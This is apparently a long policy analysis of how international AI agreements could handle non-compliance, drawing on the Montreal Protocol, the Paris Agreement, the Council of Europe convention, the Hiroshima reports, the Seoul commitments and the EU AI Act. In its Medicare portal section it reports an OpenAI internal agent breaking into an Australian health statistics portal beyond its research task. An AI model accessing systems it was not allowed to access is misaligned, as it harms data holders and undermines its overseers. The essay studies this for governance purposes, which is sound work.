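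The International Court of Justice held that the climate treaties' own procedures do not replace the ordinary rules of state responsibility. States had disagreed about this before the court. The court looked for an actual conflict between the two sets of rules, or a discernible intention to exclude the ordinary ones, and found neither. The Paris Agreement's committee cannot settle disputes, provide remedies or determine whether a state is responsible, and the agreement has a separate clause on disputes.

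A state can therefore face both a facilitative committee and a lawsuit over the same failure. The court considers that failing to submit a climate plan can be an internationally wrongful act. It also considers that a competent court could order a state to replace an inadequate plan, which the Paris committee cannot do. Even a party that has not been injured can bring a claim, though it cannot seek compensation for itself.

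This could make governments less candid with an AI committee. If Tervia admitted that its regulator had never visited a laboratory, a country harmed by a model stolen from that laboratory could cite the admission in court. The treaty could prevent this by barring the use of statements to the committee as evidence. Excluding ordinary responsibility would encourage more admissions, but the harmed country would then have no recourse outside the committee. On the court's reasoning, the treaty would have to make such an exclusion clear.

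### How AI companies differ from foam makers

Frontier AI developers are few and very large. Chinese inspectors visited more than a thousand companies in their first search for CFC-11, whereas a government could keep permanent staff at each of its leading AI developers. But this concentration also makes each developer more important to its government. An official who halts a leading developer may be blamed for losing a technological race, and local officials who depend on it for jobs and investment may try to protect it.

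An AI company might have its headquarters in one country, train models in another and serve customers almost everywhere. Suppose it splits a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations between Tervia, which hosts 0.9 × 10²⁴, and a neighbour, which hosts 0.6 × 10²⁴. Each state could truthfully report that its sites had stayed below a limit of 10²⁴. The treaty would have to apply the limit to the whole run and make both states answer for it, as well as the state where the company is based.

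AI developers guard their methods and models, whereas refrigerant factories use well-known chemistry. A regulator may not know what to ask an AI company for, and the company has commercial reasons to reveal as little as possible. The company may also not know everything its systems have done.

Governments are often customers or backers of the companies they regulate. A defence ministry that wanted a forbidden model could encourage a developer to train one without giving an order that would make the training the state's own act. The government would then have little reason to supervise the company closely.

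### Telling a company's violation from a government's

A training run that a company conducts in defiance of its government can look identical from outside to one that the government secretly ordered. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers of verification, intended to work even against a state determined to hide a violation. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and work by national intelligence agencies.

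The technical methods would mainly show what the chips did, not who ordered the work. People are more likely to know that, but each way of getting the information from them has weaknesses. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Other countries would struggle to check claims from one country's intelligence agency. A government can also choose loyal staff and threaten those who talk, so whistleblowers may expose a company's violation more easily than a government's. For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression.

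The government's reaction is further evidence of whether it backed a hidden training run. Suppose that governments back 20% of hidden runs, and that they refuse inspectors access in 80% of the cases they back and 20% of the rest, perhaps to protect unrelated military secrets. A refusal then raises the chance of government backing from 20% to 50%, which would justify closer inspection but not a verdict. Cooperation doesn't prove innocence either, because a government could hand over the company and secretly keep a copy of the model.

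The other parties need not settle who ordered the run before acting, since the model is equally dangerous either way. They could have the run halted first, as with any suspicious run, and decide later whether the government needs help with supervision or deserves a penalty.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how responsibility and knowledge can be divided. In June 2026, someone at OpenAI, an American company, asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

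The dates in the table below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could have reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | OpenAI, if it had been checking the agent's activity |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past runs | OpenAI |
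| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | Australia, as an unconfirmed incident |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal | Australia, as a confirmed weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | Australia, with its senior officials informed |

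If an AI treaty had been in force, the United States, where OpenAI is based, would most likely have been the respondent. Nothing suggests that American officials ordered the intrusion, so it would not have been an act of the state. The committee would have had to ask whether the United States required companies to monitor their agents and report such incidents, and enforced those rules. If the agent had run on servers in another country, that country might also have had duties, although it would probably have known even less than the United States.

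The United States could have reported the incident in August only if OpenAI had told it. Under the quarterly reporting proposed earlier, the United States could have honestly but wrongly reported in July that there had been no serious incidents. Australia could not have reported the incident before September, because it did not know that it was the victim.

Australia might also have had to answer questions, since its portal had let an outsider run commands without a password. The news then took nine days to get from a public inbox to the country's cyber security coordinator, so Australia would also have breached a treaty that required a report within 72 hours of the first warning. Training and better procedures can fix this kind of reporting failure.

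The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but the company's later cooperation constructive. It also concludes that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks better than a novel incident like this one. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to document the intrusion and another four to send the email. A reporting deadline that started when the company knew of the intrusion would have shortened only the last four weeks. Shortening the rest would also require a duty on companies to monitor their agents.

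### Plans, certificates and direct duties

A committee on the Montreal model would respond to the Medicare incident with an action plan for the United States. The plan might set dates for passing a reporting law, hiring inspectors and testing whether companies can detect intrusions by their own agents. The plan would address weak supervision across the industry and put the duty on a government with power over the company. But it could take years, and OpenAI would face no consequence unless American law provided one.

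Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose certifying countries instead. An international body would check whether each country's AI regulation met agreed standards, but would not certify individual companies or projects. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. This would give companies a reason to press their own governments for better regulation, as would the mutual recognition of safety tests suggested earlier. The body could judge a government's laws, staff and inspections without having to prove who ordered a particular training run.

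Withdrawing a country's certificate punishes its careful companies along with its careless ones. It would also be hard to do to a leading AI power, because other countries depend on its products. If Australia cut off all American AI over one intrusion, Australian hospitals and businesses might suffer more than OpenAI. Separate certificates for particular activities would make the threat of withdrawal more credible. A country that could not supervise autonomous agents might lose its certificate for those but keep the one for translation software. The certifying body could also start with a public warning and an action plan, as the Financial Action Task Force does with countries that have weak controls on money laundering.

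Placing duties directly on companies would deal with incidents like this one more quickly, and Australia is moving in this direction under its own law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include considering mandatory reporting and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". But a single country may have little hold over a foreign developer. The PM&C review recommends encouraging developers to do research and training in Australia, partly to increase the government's leverage over them.

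A treaty could also give companies duties to an international body. Seabed mining companies already sign contracts with the International Seabed Authority, which can fine them or suspend their rights for violations. They need those contracts because the authority controls access to the international seabed. An AI body would need something equally valuable to withhold, such as approval to use large computing sites. Powerful governments might not let it fine their companies.

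These remedies suit different duties. Companies should report incidents directly to the affected country and the treaty body, since they know the most and reporting through their own governments adds delay. A state should answer for any breach of a compute limit, even by a private company, because otherwise it could blame the company and keep the model trained in the breach. Certification suits duties such as supervising tests and security, where inspectors can judge a country's whole system better than they can judge one failure.

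### Comparing the remedies

Australia's new rules could provide evidence on whether direct duties make developers report incidents faster. Researchers could compare how long developers take to notify Australia after discovering an incident with how long the same companies take to notify countries without such a law. In the Medicare case, the delay was about four weeks. If notices to Australia started to arrive within days while others still took weeks, the law would probably be the reason. If all notices became faster, publicity or a change in company policy might explain this equally well.

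Aviation offers a way to test whether certification leads governments to supervise private companies better. The United States rates other countries' supervision of their airlines, and airlines from a country with a failing rating cannot add new services to American airports. Mexico lost its passing rating in 2021 and regained it in 2023. Researchers could compare how quickly countries improved their supervision after failing. If countries whose airlines had many American routes improved much faster than countries whose airlines had few, market access probably gave their governments a reason to act. If not, technical advice or embarrassment may have mattered more.

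Governments could also test how well inspectors can tell who is behind a violation. In an exercise, one team would play a company hiding a training run from its government, and another would play a company acting on its government's secret orders. Inspectors would examine the logs, interview the players and judge which company was acting under orders. If they were usually right, a committee could safely offer help to deceived governments and reserve penalties for those that ordered the violation. If they did little better than guessing, a treaty that treated the two cases differently would mostly reward governments for violating it through private companies.

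## What AI agreements already provide for

Governments and companies have made several agreements on AI, few of which carry penalties. But they also leave out most of what the environmental committees use to help members comply. Usually nobody is responsible for opening a case when a report is missing, asking what went wrong or agreeing on a plan. The main exception is the European Union's law on general-purpose AI models, which gave companies a year of cooperation before regulators could fine them.

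### A treaty short of members

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. This framework convention requires parties to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The convention is not yet in force, although some websites say it is. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three of the four missing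 ratifications must come from countries that are. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027, and the first reports might not be due until 2029.

Under the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public bodies and private companies. The parties meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, recommend interpretations of the text and help settle disputes. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), these recommendations are not binding and the conference has no fixed schedule. The conference can take up a dispute only by mutual consent.

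The Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to have an independent domestic body that oversees compliance. It does not set up a compliance committee or create a fund like the Montreal Protocol's, and it provides no response when a party fails to report. The Conference of the Parties can restrict a party's participation if that party has lost its Council of Europe membership over serious human rights violations, but not for breaching the convention.

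Most of the AI obligations discussed so far would also fall outside the convention. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A secret training run would often fit one of these exemptions. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

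The convention lets each party choose how to address the risks from companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its existing AI law. Hoxtell found that EU officials knew during the negotiations that complying with this law would satisfy the convention, and that they preferred wide membership to ambitious terms. The convention is therefore shallow for the EU, in the sense used by Downs and colleagues, because it requires little change in behaviour. Even a perfect compliance record would be little evidence that the convention had changed what the EU does.

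Ævarsdóttir, who reported on the draft treaty for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, expected that reporting, peer pressure and the conference's interpretations would bring progress over time, which is close to the managerial school's view. But peer pressure depends on someone examining the reports, and the treaty leaves the conference to design that process.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has published reports from companies and other organisations on how they manage AI risks. The reports answer a questionnaire that originally had 39 questions, on subjects such as testing, security and incident management.

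The first round of reporting started well. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that had committed to take part and gives a deadline of 15 April 2025. Most filed their reports by the end of April, but Amazon's is dated 31 October.

The second round has gone less well so far. In May 2026, the OECD (2026) relaunched the questionnaire in a simpler form, named about 55 organisations that had pledged to complete it, and encouraged them to do so by 1 September. By 19 November, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's public list. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that did not. Anthropic and others that had not been named in May also filed, bringing the year's total to 35 reports, up from 25 in 2025.

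These totals are a poor measure of how much of the industry the reports cover. The organisations that reported in 2026 include OpenAI and Microsoft, but also a Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. Neither Meta nor xAI appears on the list in either year. Participation is voluntary, so a company that files nothing breaks no rule.

The OECD does not review or verify the reports before publishing them. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. They found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. These problems were partly due to the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how. Fewer than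 half of the 17 organisations that had helped to develop the framework filed a report.

The exercise may still have helped some companies. Bogen and colleagues found that preparing a report could help an organisation clarify who was responsible for what and find gaps in its policies. This benefit goes mainly to organisations willing to look for gaps.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that reports state which parts an outsider has audited. They also suggest that governments consider the reports when they buy AI or choose partners. That would reward honest reporting, somewhat as Kyoto's trading rights did. But companies may resist being compared. Participants interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports.

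### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their models. Four more companies joined later. Each framework was to set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The UK government announced that the thresholds would be ready before another summit in France in early 2025.

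A week after that summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 had failed to meet every part of the promise. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken their commitment.

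Sixty per cent is higher than the rate under the Paris Agreement, where a third of governments had submitted new climate plans by October 2025. But a company can write a safety framework far more easily than a government can agree a plan for its whole economy. The commitments also let each company decide most of what its framework would contain.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its published policy. But a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more by copying what their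 competitors had already published.

Compliance is hard to check because many frameworks say that a company "may consider" an action, or will take it "as appropriate", even for steps as important as pausing development. A company can hardly break such a commitment. Seven of the 12 frameworks also scored zero on internal audit, so an outsider could not rely on the company's own auditors either.

Companies can also change their commitments, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened them without a clear justification. Revisions can be reasonable, since knowledge of AI risks changes quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. An AI company can revise its policy without anyone else's approval, whereas a country that wants to change its benchmarks under the Montreal Protocol has to persuade the other parties.

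Nobody opened a formal case when a company published a weak framework or none at all, because the commitments did not assign anyone to do so. Campaigners and researchers monitored the companies instead, and they could name companies without the long debate that delayed the Paris committee. Publicity may have hurried some companies, but eight had still not published a suitable framework about nine months after the Midas Project's report.

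California has since given such promises legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. What counts as a violation is still unclear. The law could also encourage vagueness, because a company can avoid legal risk by promising to "consider" pausing instead of promising to pause at a definite threshold.

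### The EU's year of grace

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties directly on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. This leaves companies less freedom than they had after Seoul.

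The Act phases in enforcement by date:

- **2 August 2025:** The duties began to apply to new models. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, promised that for the first year it would treat signatories still working on their commitments as acting in good faith, and help them comply.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gained the power to impose fines for breaches of these duties.
- **2 August 2027:** Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.

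The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

Even now that fines are available, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a company before requiring a measure. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This is the nearest AI equivalent of a Montreal action plan, because the party at fault proposes the remedy and a higher body turns it into an obligation. The Commission has more power than Montreal's committee, which needs the agreement of the assembled governments.

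The EU therefore combined help and penalties differently from the two-track designs described earlier. Every signatory got the same lenient year, regardless of which duty it had missed or why. This was simple to administer and suited a period when companies and regulators were still working out what the rules meant. But it gave a careless company as much time as an honest one. A year of grace would also be far too long for a compute limit.

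By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine companies for only four months, too short a time to judge whether this power changes their behaviour. The Act deals with refusal better than the voluntary schemes do. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but both must still obey the Act. A similar law would be harder to create between states, because the EU already had a court, a regulator and a market that companies want to enter.

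### Proposals from late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out the idea in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

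Those four subjects do not include a response to non-compliance. A compact could still be the starting point for one, because a missed disclosure could open a case and independent checks could test what a government had disclosed. The G20 also includes the United States and China, whereas China has not signed the Council of Europe's convention. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. Britain might therefore join its own compact before it has a dedicated law to make companies comply with the compact.

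Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day, that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each one.

Under this approach, companies provide evidence before they act, whereas the environmental committees ask for explanations afterwards. This suits dangers that are hard to reverse. But someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, and the companies would need to agree on how to respond if one of them went ahead anyway. If the only response were for the others to abandon the limit too, the agreement would have the same weakness as a compute limit between rival states.

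Altman and Brockman suggested measuring AI ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game, misses much of what makes models capable, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

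Suppose a developer in Tervia, the invented country from earlier sections, has a model exactly at the perplexity limit. The developer stops improving the model's text prediction and instead uses its computing power to reward the model for breaking into computer systems. The model becomes more dangerous, but its perplexity score barely changes. The developer has filed an accurate report and broken no rule, so a committee would have no breach to correct. The parties would have to change the measure, as governments did with the rules for oil tankers.

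### The missing parts

The table below compares the existing instruments with the main elements of the environmental procedures.

| | Framework Convention | Hiroshima reports | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None for a missing report | None | None | The Commission can act on incident reports, expert alerts or its own monitoring |
| Committee | None, only a conference of all parties | None | None | The AI Office, a regulator |
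| Assistance | General cooperation, with no fund | Guidance and shared tools | None | Guidance and dialogue |
| Plan | None | None | Each company writes and revises its own | Company offers that the Commission can make binding |
| Consequence | None for breaking the convention | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation | Fines, restriction or withdrawal of a model |

The three instruments without penalties are therefore a poor test of facilitation, because their mixed results come from members making promises that nobody followed up. The Paris Agreement's committee has no penalties either, but it wrote to governments that had not reported, and many of them answered. No AI instrument has a fund like the Montreal Protocol's.

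Governments have an early chance to add some of the missing parts to the Framework Convention. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and it also decides how reporting will work. It could adopt an automatic trigger like the Paris Agreement's. Without such a trigger, the conference need not act until the Council of Europe's Secretary General calls a meeting, or a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers requests one.

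The conference must adopt these rules by consensus, so a single party could block them. Five founding members would probably agree more easily than forty would later. Penalties would be harder to add, because they would probably need an amendment, which takes effect only after every party has accepted it.
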